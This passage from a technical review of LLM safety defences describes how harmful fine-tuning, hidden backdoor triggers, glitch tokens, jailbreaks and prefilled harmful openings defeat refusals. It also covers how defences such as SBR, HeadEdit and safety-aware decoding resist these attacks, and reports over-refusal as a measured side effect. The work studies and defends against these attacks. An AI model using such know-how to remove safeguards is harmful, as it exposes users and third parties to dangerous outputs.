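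SBR's results hold up well when more of the data is harmful. When Lu and colleagues varied the harmful share from 5 to 30 percent on the sentiment task, SBR's harmful score ranged from 4.1 to 8.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.4 to 6.5 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 4.2 to 10.3 on Gemma 1.1 7B. The score also stayed low through 50 passes over the data. Three of the four Qwen scores for Vaccine, a rival method, are identical to its Llama scores. The average printed beside them fits only the Llama row, so somebody probably copied the scores by mistake, but SBR's own rows don't have this problem.

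The penalty weight λ doesn't need fine adjustment. On the sentiment task, the harmful score was 67.8 without the penalty, 5.8 at a weight of 50, 7.2 at 100 and 4.1 at 200. At 200, accuracy fell from 94.6 to 92.9 percent.

Lu and colleagues also tried a backdoor, a hidden trigger that turns harmful behaviour on. In half of the harmful examples, the question ended in a trigger and the reply complied, while the rest had no trigger and the reply was a refusal. The undefended model had a harmful score of 65.7 with the trigger but only 3.2 without it, so a provider who tested it without the trigger would have missed the backdoor. SBR kept the score with the trigger to 4.7, compared with 16.9 for DeepAlign and 31.4 for Lisa, while Vaccine and Booster made almost no difference. This is the paper's most impressive result, because none of the anchors contained the trigger.

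### Why the last layer, and why one anchor

Lu and colleagues tested whether the position matters by moving the penalty to other layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful score was 76.8 at layer 2, worse than with no defence. It declined slowly with depth and was still 55.9 at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer.

They attribute the drop to how much of the model remains after the constraint. If the penalty is at layer 30, training can still use the last two layers to rebuild a harmful reply. Attention makes this easier, because SBR constrains only one position and the last two layers can still attend to unconstrained vectors at all earlier positions. After layer 32, there is no more attention and nothing left to train. Scale may also contribute to the contrast. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, so the same penalty weight would constrain early layers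 less, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. That could explain why the penalty failed at layer 2, but it less convincingly explains the 50-point fall between layers 30 and 32.

The number of anchors had little effect on the results. A single randomly drawn anchor reduced the harmful score on the sentiment task from 67.8 to about 6, and Lu and colleagues repeated this three times. They chose eight anchors because accuracy was slightly better, and found that 16 or more slowed training without improving the results much.

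It is surprising that one stored vector protects against questions about drugs, fraud and violence. Lu and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the original model. They measured how far the states of other prompts were from the state of an anchor prompt, a question about making a bomb. The average distance was about 2.5 for 100 unseen harmful questions and about 6.8 for 100 harmless prompts. This suggests that refusals share a small region of the space. If so, holding one point of the region in place may hold the rest too, while harmless prompts are too far away to be noticeably affected.

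The harmless prompts were all sentences from film reviews, though, so the distances may partly reflect the difference between questions and reviews. Harmless questions with alarming words, such as the one about household cleaners, would have made a better comparison. Testing SBR on them would also have shown whether it causes over-refusal, which Lu and colleagues did not measure.

After training with SBR, the harmful questions still clustered around the anchor, and Lu and colleagues take this to confirm that the defence works. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, give a reason to doubt that inference, which is that a model can keep harmful prompts well apart from harmless ones and still answer them. They trained three models on harmful examples with no defence and then fitted probes to the vectors at the last token of the prompt. In the late layers, the probes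 still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97 percent of the time, even though the models now complied with at least 96 percent of harmful requests.

### What the anchors leave free

SBR measures its penalty at a chokepoint, the final hidden state, but enforces it by changing weights throughout the model. After training, no mechanism at that point compares a user's prompt with the anchors or corrects a state that has moved. The protection is again a learned tendency in the weights, like the one refusal training produces, so the plain-language summary's claim of safety "no matter how its internal settings are altered" is too strong.

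The redundancy that defeated the other defences is also still present. With Lu and colleagues' settings, training adjusts about 42 million add-on weights, while eight anchors fix only 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. A vast range of weight settings would reproduce every stored state exactly and still answer other harmful prompts. The geometry of the last layer guarantees something only about the anchor prompts. Behaviour on other prompts depends on how training generalises, and in the experiments it generalised very well.

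The stored states also cover only one position, the last token of the prompt. The vector there determines the first token of the reply, and the penalty does not apply to later vectors. In the three-token model, SBR ensures that the reply opens with "Sorry" but does not constrain the tokens after it.

Opening with a refusal is often enough to prevent a harmful answer, because even base models rarely follow an apology with one. Harmful training can change this. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on harmful programming examples, without a defence, and sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to open with a refusal. The probability was above 90 percent for 32 requests, and for 22 of those the reply began as a refusal and then turned harmful.

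Many reasoning models open even their refusals with "Okay", so anchoring the state at the end of the prompt would preserve that word and little else. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* predicts whether such a model would refuse by reading the last layer's vector only after the whole chain of reasoning and the tokens that close it. A provider can't store that vector in advance as easily, because it depends on what the model has just written. Lu and colleagues tested three models, none of which was a reasoning model.

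Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR doesn't address attacks made through the prompt. If a jailbreak already moved the original model's state away from refusal, a fine-tuned model that reproduces the original perfectly will also comply.

### A harsher test

Tian and colleagues also ran what seems to be the only independent test of SBR. They trained five models on 300 harmful examples, then asked them for malicious code. They compared SBR with other defences, including their own, SafeHold. SafeHold uses eight fixed harmful prompts and has two parts. One keeps the probabilities of the reply's first token close to the original model's by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The other trains the model to produce every token of a two-sentence stock refusal.

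| Training on harmful examples only | Attack success, average of five models |
| --- | --- |
| Original models, before training | 52.0% |
| No defence | 95.1% |
| SBR | 73.1% |
| SafeHold, first-token part only | 71.9% |
| Lisa | 47.4% |
| SafeHold, whole-refusal part only | 43.3% |
| SafeHold, both parts | 23.1% |

The original models already complied with 52 percent of these requests, and SBR can't be expected to do better than the model it imitates. Its result of 73.1 percent, though very different from a harmful score below 6, means it undid about half of the damage. Results also varied widely between models. On one set of cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 40.9 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder and 48.5 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, but 97.0 percent on Mistral 7B, where SBR gave no protection.

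Tian and colleagues tested SBR under harder conditions than Lu and colleagues did. They mixed no harmless data with the harmful examples, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times as high. They followed the published method for SBR, but a weight of 50 that suits gentle training may be wrong for training this aggressive. Their results therefore don't overturn the earlier ones on mixed data, but they do show that the bottleneck argument gives no general guarantee, since it relies on the geometry of the last layer, which is the same at any learning rate.

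The first-token part of SafeHold does nearly the same job as SBR by other means. With a fixed unembedding matrix, matching the final hidden state also matches the probabilities of the next token. Both methods used a handful of harmful prompts and constrained one position, and their results were within about a point of each other. So it may matter little whether a provider anchors the state or the probabilities computed from it. Extending the training further into the reply mattered much more. Adding the first word of the refusal as a training target to the first-token part lowered attack success only to 61.7 percent, whereas adding the full refusal lowered it to 23.1 percent. Lisa's better result fits this pattern, since it alternates between training on the customer's examples and on complete safe replies.

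SafeHold's result probably overstates how well it works by a little, because Tian and colleagues tried three weights for the whole-refusal part on the same benchmarks they used for the main comparison and kept the best. Halving that weight raises average attack success across all their tests from 23.1 to 48.5 percent, slightly worse than Lisa, and doubling it raises the average to 37.6 percent. Lu and colleagues found SBR much less sensitive to its weight, though they varied it under milder conditions.

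Tian and colleagues also measured over-refusal on the harmless XSTest prompts. Llama 3.2 3B refused 7.6 percent of them before training and 9.2 percent after training with SBR. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the rate rose from 0.4 to 20.5 percent. Training without a defense raised the rates to 75.9 and 48.6 percent, so SBR limited the increase but did not prevent it.

### Attackers who know about the defence

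None of these experiments used an attack designed to defeat SBR. In their appendices, Lu and colleagues extend the tests to other models and prove that random training directions can undo safety, but every customer there trains as if the defence weren't present. Tian and colleagues made the training harsher but didn't aim it at the anchors. No other published study seems to have tested an attack designed to defeat SBR.

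A mixture with one harmful example in ten is a fair model of a careless customer's data, but a determined customer can choose the harmful share. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) explicitly presents its defence's results on mixed data as protection against accidental contamination, and makes no claim from them about an attacker who sets that share. The results of Lu and colleagues go somewhat further, covering harmful shares of up to 30 percent and a backdoor.

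Customers can also disguise the harmful material. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, note that existing defences work well when openly harmful examples are mixed with harmless ones. When they hid harmful content inside harmless examples, classifiers that screen training data caught far less of it. SBR has an advantage here because it does not depend on identifying harmful examples. However, Lu and colleagues used only openly harmful examples, so whether SBR would hold up against disguised ones is an open question.

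Testing a defence against data made to evade it need not be a large project. *GradShield* (2026) filters training data using a signal connected with the first token of the reply. Its appendix reports a test in which every harmful example was altered to avoid that signal. The attack success rate was 100 percent without the filter and 7 percent with it, close to the 4 percent before any fine-tuning. SBR constrains the same point in the reply, so a similar test would reveal more about its strength than tests on another model or dataset.

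All of this assumes the provider runs the training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune them with L_task alone, and the released model contains no part of SBR to resist this. Other defences try to prepare a model for such fine-tuning before release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including Vaccine and Booster, on four open-weight models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than before. One defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the models, but on Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

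## The unembedding matrix

Changing the unembedding matrix W can change a model's reply even if the final hidden state stays the same, so a developer can correct the model's behaviour by editing W without changing the layers below it. The possible corrections depend on which patterns of scores W can produce.

### Scores that move together

Llama 3.1 8B calculates about 128,000 scores at each step, one for each token in its vocabulary, from 4,096 numbers, which is the model's width. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) points out that if the scores for any collection of inputs are put in a table with one row per input, the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed this width. All the score patterns the model can produce therefore lie in a subspace with about 3 percent as many dimensions as there are tokens.

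In the three-token model, a state (a, b) gives "Sorry" a score of 2a, "Sure" 2b and "The" a + b, so "The" always scores halfway between the other two. It can never be the most likely token, whatever the layers compute. No change to the state can raise the score of "Sorry" without changing at least one of the other two scores.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that if the rank of the table of true log-probabilities for a language exceeds the model's width by more than one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context.

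The rank limit matters less for the tokens a model is likely to write. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a state of two numbers can give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size, if the token vectors are well placed. In the example, changing the vector for "The" from (1, 1) to (2, 2) would let it become the most likely token. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends the result to the top several tokens and finds that even a random matrix works well for a fairly large number of them. So the rank limit does not prevent a model from producing harmful replies. Its main effect on safety work is that any edit to the state shifts many tokens' scores together.

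### The signal that travels back

Godey and Artzi argue that the matrix also suppresses much of the training signal. After each prediction, training computes a correction g with one entry per token, which is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token was the right one. The layers below receive only

Wᵀ g

which has as many entries as the state. In the three-token model, the correction (1, 1, −2) becomes (0, 0) and disappears, because no change to the state can move "Sorry" and "Sure" one way and "The" the other.

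In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part of the correction is 95 to 99 percent as long as the whole. The surviving part is perpendicular to the lost part, so by Pythagoras's theorem it is still 14 to 31 percent as long as the whole.

One experiment tested whether the loss matters by training eight models of about 2 billion weights with identical layers but output matrices of different rank, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss about 16 times faster.

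Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts that part of the correction never reaches the layers but disputes that this is harmful. That part still trains the matrix, and removing it from the matrix's updates raised the loss of a small model from 2.26 to 2.89. A matrix of lower rank also restricts what a model can express, so the experiment with eight models can't separate that effect from a weaker training signal. Murugan separated them by leaving the forward calculation unchanged and reducing only the rank of the signal sent back. Halving the signal's rank raised the loss by 0.06, whereas halving the rank of the matrix raised it by 0.18. The model had only 2.26 million weights, though, so the proportions may differ at realistic sizes.

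A later experiment gives the original claim some support. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a second output route that copies tokens from earlier in the text, and models of up to 1.7 billion weights learned faster. Most of the benefit disappeared when they kept the new route but blocked its training signal from reaching the layers. The route also didn't help models with a vocabulary of 257 symbols, which is smaller than their width, so they have no bottleneck. But blocking the signal also stops the layers from learning to support copying, so the dispute remains open. Refusal training sends its corrections through the same matrix, so any real loss of training signal would hurt it too, but none of these three papers measured refusals.

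### Tokens that training hardly touched

The same correction determines how each row of the matrix changes. At every step, training moves the row w for token v by

Δw = −η (pᵥ − yᵥ) h

where η is the step size, pᵥ is the token's predicted probability, and yᵥ is 1 if the token was correct and 0 otherwise. A token that never appears in the training text is never correct, so every step pushes its row away from the current state. All such rows receive similar pushes and end up pointing in similar directions.

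Such tokens exist because developers often build the tokenizer and train the model on different text. GPT-2's vocabulary, for instance, contains fragments of usernames. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the shared direction to find under-trained tokens. They averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused and ranked the other tokens by how closely their rows matched this average. In models with a separate input embedding matrix, they looked instead for unusually short input vectors. They then tested the candidates with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. Llama 3 8B gave 556 of its 2,540 candidates a probability below 1 percent. These were about 0.4 percent of its vocabulary, within the typical range of 0.1 to 1 percent.

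These tokens can weaken refusals because safety training has presumably never covered them either. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens, a wider group that causes erratic behaviour, can bypass safety mechanisms across model families. Editing the tokens' embeddings cut the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 96.4 to 2.9 percent.

A provider can also repair such tokens without changing the model. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaces each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. One example of a faulty token is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, which a model took for a game about building forts. The paper counts a token as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this test, 17.2 percent of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B is faulty, far more than the share that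 was undertrained. The method repaired 85.1 percent of faulty tokens on average across ten models and broke no normal ones. The replacements are deliberately non-canonical, so a service that also converts its input to canonical form would have to apply the patch afterwards.

### How HeadEdit works

He et al. designed HeadEdit for models that have the right information in the final hidden state but still behave wrongly. They tested it on three mistakes: refusing harmless requests, calling tools needlessly, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

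The method starts with prompts on which the model makes the mistake, and pairs two completions of each. The bad completion y⁻ is what the model wrote. For a wrongly refused request, the good completion y⁺ is a reference answer, or the model's own answer after an instruction saying that the request is harmless. The model reads the prompt x with each completion attached, and the method summarises the final hidden states along the completion as one vector, g. The difference for pair i is

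δᵢ = g(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) − g(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺)

He and colleagues subtract the average difference from every δᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix D. A singular value decomposition then factors this matrix:

D = L Σ Rᵀ

The columns of R, called right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the differences vary along them. The first few, at most eight, become the columns of a matrix V.

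Subtracting the average difference is surprising, because simpler methods use it as their direction. The aim is to discard contrasts common to all pairs, which may reflect only format or tone, but the subtraction can also discard useful information. For Llama's tool calls, the eight directions captured only 43 percent of the average difference, measured by squared length, so He and colleagues added the average back in that case.

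When the model answers a new prompt, HeadEdit changes the final hidden state h to

h′ = (I − αVVᵀ) h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and VVᵀh is the part of h that lies along the chosen directions. An α of 1 removes that part and an α of 2 reverses it. The rest of h, which is at right angles to those directions, stays the same.

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix shows why this is also an edit to the matrix:

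W h′ = W (I − αVVᵀ) h = (W − α(WV)Vᵀ) h

Editing the state gives the same scores as multiplying the original state by W − α(WV)Vᵀ instead of W at that step. The subtracted term has rank at most the number of directions in V. The software computes WV once and subtracts α(WV)(Vᵀh) from the scores at the edited step, without building the second matrix. With eight directions and the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, WV would have about a million entries, compared with more than 500 million in W.

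In the three-token model, harmful fine-tuning had moved the state to (0.5, 2), which gives "Sure" a probability of 79 percent. Let V be the single direction (1, −1)/√2, which measures how far the first number exceeds the second. The part of the state along V is (−0.75, 0.75). With α = 1, subtracting it gives (1.25, 1.25), so all three tokens score 2.5 and are equally likely. With α = 2, subtracting it twice gives (2, 0.5), the state before fine-tuning, and "Sorry" returns to 79 percent. The equivalent edit to the matrix for α = 2 swaps the vectors of "Sorry" and "Sure" and leaves "The" unchanged.

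The same swap would turn a correct refusal into "Sure", because the edit applies whether or not the refusal is right. He and colleagues therefore used separate prompts to choose α and the number of directions. For over-refusal, they accepted only settings under which the model refused at least as many unsafe requests as before.

They edit only the step that produces the first token of the reply. This can be enough because the opening words strongly influence what follows, as Qi and colleagues found.

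### Results on three models

He and colleagues tested HeadEdit on three small chat models. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the edit.

| | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests answered | 57.3 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 69.5 | 90.8 → 93.1 |
| Unsafe requests refused | 70.5 → 70.5 | 72.7 → 72.7 | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Correct decisions to answer or refuse | 60.6 → 71.6 | 65.7 → 70.3 | 85.1 → 86.9 |
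| Tool used when not needed | 97.8 → 52.9 | 32.2 → 18.8 | 100.0 → 68.3 |
| Tool used when needed | 99.7 → 80.9 | 42.2 → 38.7 | 98.3 → 86.6 |
| Correct decisions about tools | 57.0 → 66.1 | 52.0 → 54.9 | 63.2 → 67.0 |
| Correct answers despite user pressure | 37.8 → 47.1 | 25.3 → 30.9 | 42.7 → 49.4 |

After the edit, the models answered more harmless requests without answering more unsafe ones, though they still answered over a quarter of the unsafe requests. The edit could also make individual decisions worse. In one of the paper's samples, Llama gave general advice on reaching undecided voters with AI-generated messages before the edit and refused after it.

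The edit reduced unnecessary tool calls, but every model also made fewer of the calls it needed. Still, the edit made tool use more selective. Before it, Qwen3-4B called a tool almost every time, whether or not the task required one. Afterwards, it called one in 81 percent of the tasks that required a tool and 53 percent of those that didn't.

HeadEdit works best where the final hidden state already contains the right answer. On the tool task, a linear probe on that state ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 93.9 percent of the time. A probe limited to HeadEdit's eight directions did so 81.0 percent of the time. HeadEdit corrected 56.8 percent of the model's errors when both probes had correctly classified whether a tool was needed, and 16.0 percent when both were wrong. Editing along random directions had almost no effect, even when it changed the scores by the same amount.

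The side effects on general ability were mostly small. On mathematics, the edits changed the accuracy of Gemma and Llama by less than a point, but the edit against yielding to users lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.2 points. The same edit raised Qwen's score on graduate-level science questions by 3.8 points, while Llama's fell by 0.6 to 3.2 points depending on the edit. The edits didn't change speed, and Qwen3-4B produced 28.3 tokens per second with or without them. About 50 pairs were enough for some improvement on over-refusal, and the gains became steadier at 400 to 550.

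### Steering and preference tuning

Activation steering also changes a model's vectors while it runs, but usually in the middle layers. He and colleagues compared HeadEdit with four such methods, and it had the highest accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and task and the second highest in the other two. Some of its leads were narrow, such as on Qwen's refusals, where it reached 71.6 percent and adding the average difference at a middle layer reached 69.7. On Llama's tool decisions, adding the average difference did better than HeadEdit, at 70.0 percent against 67.0. He and colleagues also tried too few settings to tune two of the four methods thoroughly, so the comparison may slightly favor HeadEdit.

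Preference tuning with DPO is a stronger baseline. It used the same models and the same pairs, but changed weights throughout the layers. In all three models, HeadEdit was more accurate on tool decisions, while DPO was better at resisting user pressure. DPO was also much better on Gemma's refusals, at 80.0 percent against 70.3 for HeadEdit. But it made Llama too compliant. The tuned model answered nearly every harmless request, but the share of unsafe requests it answered rose from 31.8 to 58.5 percent.

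Combining HeadEdit with DPO improved on DPO alone in six of the nine cases. But when He and colleagues added HeadEdit to the tuned Qwen3-4B, the share of unsafe requests the model answered rose from 25.0 to 38.6 percent. They had reused the settings chosen for the untuned model without checking that they preserved refusals in the tuned one. A provider that updates a model's weights would need to repeat that check.

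### Who controls the edit

He and colleagues took the unsafe requests from a standard benchmark and didn't test jailbreaks or prompts written to defeat the edit. If a jailbreak removes the signs of harm from the final hidden state, rescaling a few directions in that state can't restore them. An edit to the first token also doesn't directly prevent a reply that begins safely from turning harmful later. The method also improved a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on all three tasks, but even that model is small by 2026 standards.

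The unembedding matrix scores every token a model writes, so an edit there covers all of the output if it runs at every step. But HeadEdit leaves the stored weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can restore the original behaviour by leaving the edit out. They can also strengthen the unwanted behaviour by changing the sign or size of α.

An earlier method shows how easily such an edit reverses. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, trained a matrix S that changes every token's output vector e to

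e′ = (I + εS) e

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the method lowered the probability of toxic text from 52.0 to 12.9 percent, though perplexity rose from 25.5 to 36.9. To control sentiment, the method uses one trained matrix and changes just the sign of ε, which only the provider can set in a hosted model. After neutral prompts, GPT-2 Large wrote positive text 90.7 percent of the time with one sign and 8.0 percent with the other.

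## The sampler

The sampler can change one token's score without changing the others. No edit to the final hidden state can do this, because the unembedding matrix ties the scores together. But scores and token numbers contain little information about meaning, so safety measures at the sampler need another way to identify harm. Some mix in scores from a model with stronger refusals. Others use a classifier to read the text and roll the reply back when it detects harm, or insert tokens that prompt the model to reconsider.

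### Mixing in scores from a safer model

The early form of score mixing is SafeDecoding, a method from 2024. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to refuse more reliably and runs the two side by side, as Wang, Zhu and Cheng explain in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025). For the first few tokens of a reply, the sampler gives each candidate token x the value

F(x) = P(x) + α [P_safe(x) − P(x)]

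Here P is the original model's probability, P_safe is the safer copy's, and α sets how far to move from P towards P_safe. The sampler then rescales the resulting values and picks a token.

In the three-token model, suppose a jailbreak has raised the original's probability for "Sure" to 79 percent and left "Sorry" at 4 percent, while the safer copy gives "Sure" 4 percent and "Sorry" 79 percent. Both give the remaining probability to "The". With α = 0.3, the mixture gives "Sure" 56 percent and "Sorry" 26 percent. With α = 0.8, it gives "Sure" 19 percent and "Sorry" 64 percent. A sampler that always picks the most likely token would start to refuse once α passed 0.5.

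SafeDecoding also limits the choice to tokens ranked high by both models. It takes the top k tokens from each and increases k until the two lists share a set number of tokens. If one shared token were enough in this example, the lists would first overlap at k = 2, when one contains "Sure" and "The" and the other contains "Sorry" and "The". The sampler would then have to choose "The" and could not start the refusal with "Sorry", even though the safer copy strongly favoured it.

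The method needs a safer copy of the model, as large as the original, and it protects mainly the opening words of a reply. Wang and colleagues tested it on replies that already began with 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded 30.6 percent of the time with the defence and 32.4 percent without it.

### A small model that guides a large one

Wang and colleagues replaced the full-sized copy with TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion weights that takes much less compute to train. They taught it to break off harmful answers midway, using the training method of Qi and colleagues. Their system, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), also uses the small model to speed up the large one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model computes its probabilities for all the drafted positions in a single pass. The sampler works through the draft and discards everything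 after the first token it rejects.

A small model is also worse at mathematics and most other things, so a fixed α either damages ordinary answers or gives too little protection. SSD therefore adjusts the mixing according to how often the models agree. For each group of b tokens, it computes the match ratio:

β = (drafted tokens that the mixture accepted) / b

The ratio is the share of drafted tokens that the mixture accepts, so accepting six of seven gives 0.86. It was clearly lower on harmful requests than on mathematics questions, especially early in the reply, because a jailbroken large model tends to comply while the small model refuses.

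SSD starts by choosing from the tokens that both models rank high, with α = 0.3 for the Llama 2 models. If the large model's top-ranked tokens are missing from this shared list, SSD uses the large model's own list, which preserves answers that the small model would not have produced. When the match ratio falls below a threshold, SSD merges the two lists and raises α to 0.8. In the three-token example, merging each model's top token gives "Sure" and "Sorry", so the refusal is available again and SSD selects it.

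On Llama 2 13B, SSD reduced the success rate of attacks with 20 harmful opening tokens from 32.4 to 5.5 percent. On Vicuna, an older model with weak refusals, it reduced the rate from 68.8 to 10.3 percent, while training Vicuna itself on the same kind of examples reduced it only to 26.7 percent. Each token took 0.71 times as long as usual on Llama 2 13B and 0.92 times as long on Vicuna, so SSD is a rare safety measure that saves time. The main drawback was a lower score in school mathematics, which fell from 32.3 to 26.5 on Llama 2 13B. False refusals on Llama 2 7B rose only from 20.0 to 20.8 percent.

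A later comparison is less favourable. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares SSD and SafeDecoding with its own method, Neuron Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD). The results for Llama 3.1 8B are as follows.

| | Attack success after 20 harmful tokens | Mathematics accuracy | Errors on XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
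| No defence | 49.4% | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| SafeDecoding | 46.1% | 68.7% | 14.9% |
| SSD | 4.9% | 69.1% | 31.6% |
| NGSD | 3.6% | 78.8% | 21.8% |

SSD still stopped most attacks, but it lowered mathematics accuracy by 12 points and doubled the errors on XSTest. On Vicuna, Shen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 32.1 percent, while Wang and colleagues had reported 10.3 percent with the same small model and judge. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the size of the difference suggests that SSD is sensitive to details of training or settings.

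NGSD mixes scores only when disagreement between the models builds up. At each token, it measures how far apart their probabilities are:

I = ½ Σ |P(x) − P_safe(x)|

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and I is 0.75 in the three-token example. A running total v then changes to

v ← (1 − 1/τ) v + I

where τ controls how quickly old disagreements fade. When v crosses a threshold, the sampler mixes the scores for that one token and resets v. Before the reply starts, the large model rates how dangerous the prompt is, and the rating sets α to 0.9 or 0.1. Most tokens in a harmless answer therefore come from the large model alone, which probably explains the smaller loss in mathematics. On Qwen3 8B, which refused well to begin with, neither NGSD nor SSD reduced mathematics accuracy, and there was little left for either to improve except on some jailbreaks.

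### Refusals that don't stop

Changing scores can also prevent a model from ending its reply. It normally ends when the sampler picks a reserved end token. Shen and colleagues observed that pushing probability towards refusal phrases disturbs the balance between this token and words that would continue the text. After "I cannot fulfill your request", the most likely continuation may be the same sentence again. In their example, Vicuna under SSD begins a harmful answer, breaks off with a refusal and then keeps repeating the refusal. They found similar behaviour in defences that insert safety text into the context.

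To stop the model from repeating refusals endlessly, Shen and colleagues apply a set of rules to the most recent text. Once a refusal phrase appears, the model may write at most 128 more tokens, preferably stopping at the end of a sentence. Emoji, repeated spaces and abnormal characters also trigger the rules. Shen and colleagues maintain that harmless requests never do, but they report no measurements of this, and harmless replies can also contain emoji or the words "I cannot". They also don't report how often the repetition occurs. Attack success rates wouldn't reveal it, since an endless refusal contains nothing harmful.

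### Mixing across different vocabularies

SafeDecoding, SSD and NGSD all require the two models to share a vocabulary. Otherwise, token number 500 might be "the" in one model and part of a surname in the other, and adding their probabilities would make no sense. This requirement is a problem for specialist models, such as those that hospitals or banks fine-tune. Fine-tuning may have weakened their refusals, but there may be no small, safe model from the same family to pair them with.

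AlignBeam, a method by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), translates between vocabularies through text. At each step, it takes the safe model's 50 likeliest tokens, turns each into characters and passes these to the specialist's tokenizer. If the result is a single token d, the sampler gives it the value

f(d) = α p_safe(s) + (1 − α) p(d)

where s is the safe model's token for the same text. If the text becomes several tokens, the default version drops it, which happens to about 12 percent of the safe model's tokens when the models come from different families.

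The method uses this mixture to choose three different first tokens and extends each into a short opening, usually six tokens long. The specialist completes all three replies alone. A 3-billion-parameter model then rates how harmful each reply is, and the system returns the one rated least harmful.

Chawla and colleagues tested five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safe model. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. The finance model's rate rose from 29.6 to 94.8 percent, and the medical model's from 40.2 to 91.7. Nearly all the effect came from the first few tokens, where refusal training is also concentrated. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the first token alone gave a refusal rate of 30.4 percent, and mixing three more raised it to 92.7 percent. The mathematics model needed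 20 mixed tokens, because with only six it tended to refuse and then answer anyway.

The main drawback was over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.3 percent of a set of harmless requests chosen to be difficult, up from 11.0 percent. Its refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent, but Chawla and colleagues list all 450 prompts in that test, including harmful ones, so some of these refusals may have been correct. Lowering α did not help much. This may be partly because the formula considers only tokens on the safe model's list, so the safe model limits what the specialist can write even when its probabilities carry little weight.

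Producing three replies takes about five times as much computation as usual, and producing one takes about twice as much. With one reply, accuracy on medical and mathematical questions fell by only 0.4 points. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the safety gain one reply captures, giving about 80 percent in one place and all of it in another.

A much simpler baseline, starting every reply of the same Llama model with fixed words, led to refusals on 97.7 percent of AdvBench, compared with 94.4 percent for AlignBeam. But it also caused slightly more refusals of harmless requests, 23.7 percent against 22.3. For this model, most of the benefit comes from controlling the opening, and the translated scores add little. Neither approach helps much when harm appears after the opening. On a collection of longer and more indirect jailbreaks, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate only from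 19.5 to 21.0 percent.

### Rolling back and trying again

A system that can delete part of a reply and generate it again doesn't need to predict from the first words whether the reply will be harmful. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user can't yet see. After every 20 new tokens, a separate safety classifier checks the request and the reply so far. If it detects harm, the system deletes the buffer and generates those tokens again, up to five times.

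The rollback also removes the deleted tokens' keys and values from the KV cache but keeps those of the prompt, so the model may well produce the same answer again. When Hu and colleagues simply let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct retry, 10.1 percent of its replies to a set of safety questions were harmful, compared with 12.3 percent with no intervention.

Changing the context before the new attempt gave better results. The system shows the model the request and its own reply, then asks for a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The self-criticism fills the buffer, and the reply continues from it. The harmful rate fell to 4.5 percent. Quality, the percentage of comparisons won against a reference model, was 56.0, compared with 58.3 for plain retries. Supplying the opening phrase without asking for self-criticism gave a harmful rate of 6.1 percent, so the model's own explanation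 helped beyond the effect of the apology.

Hu and colleagues also tested how much rollback helps compared with changing scores throughout the reply. They used contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of an uncensored model:

z′ = z − α z_unsafe

Applying this subtraction to every token at α = 1 reduced the harmful rate to 6.6 percent, but quality fell to almost zero. The two models probably give similar scores to most of the words that make a sentence fluent, so the subtraction cancels those scores too. Applying it only after the classifier found harm gave a harmful rate of 4.6 percent and a quality of 49.6.

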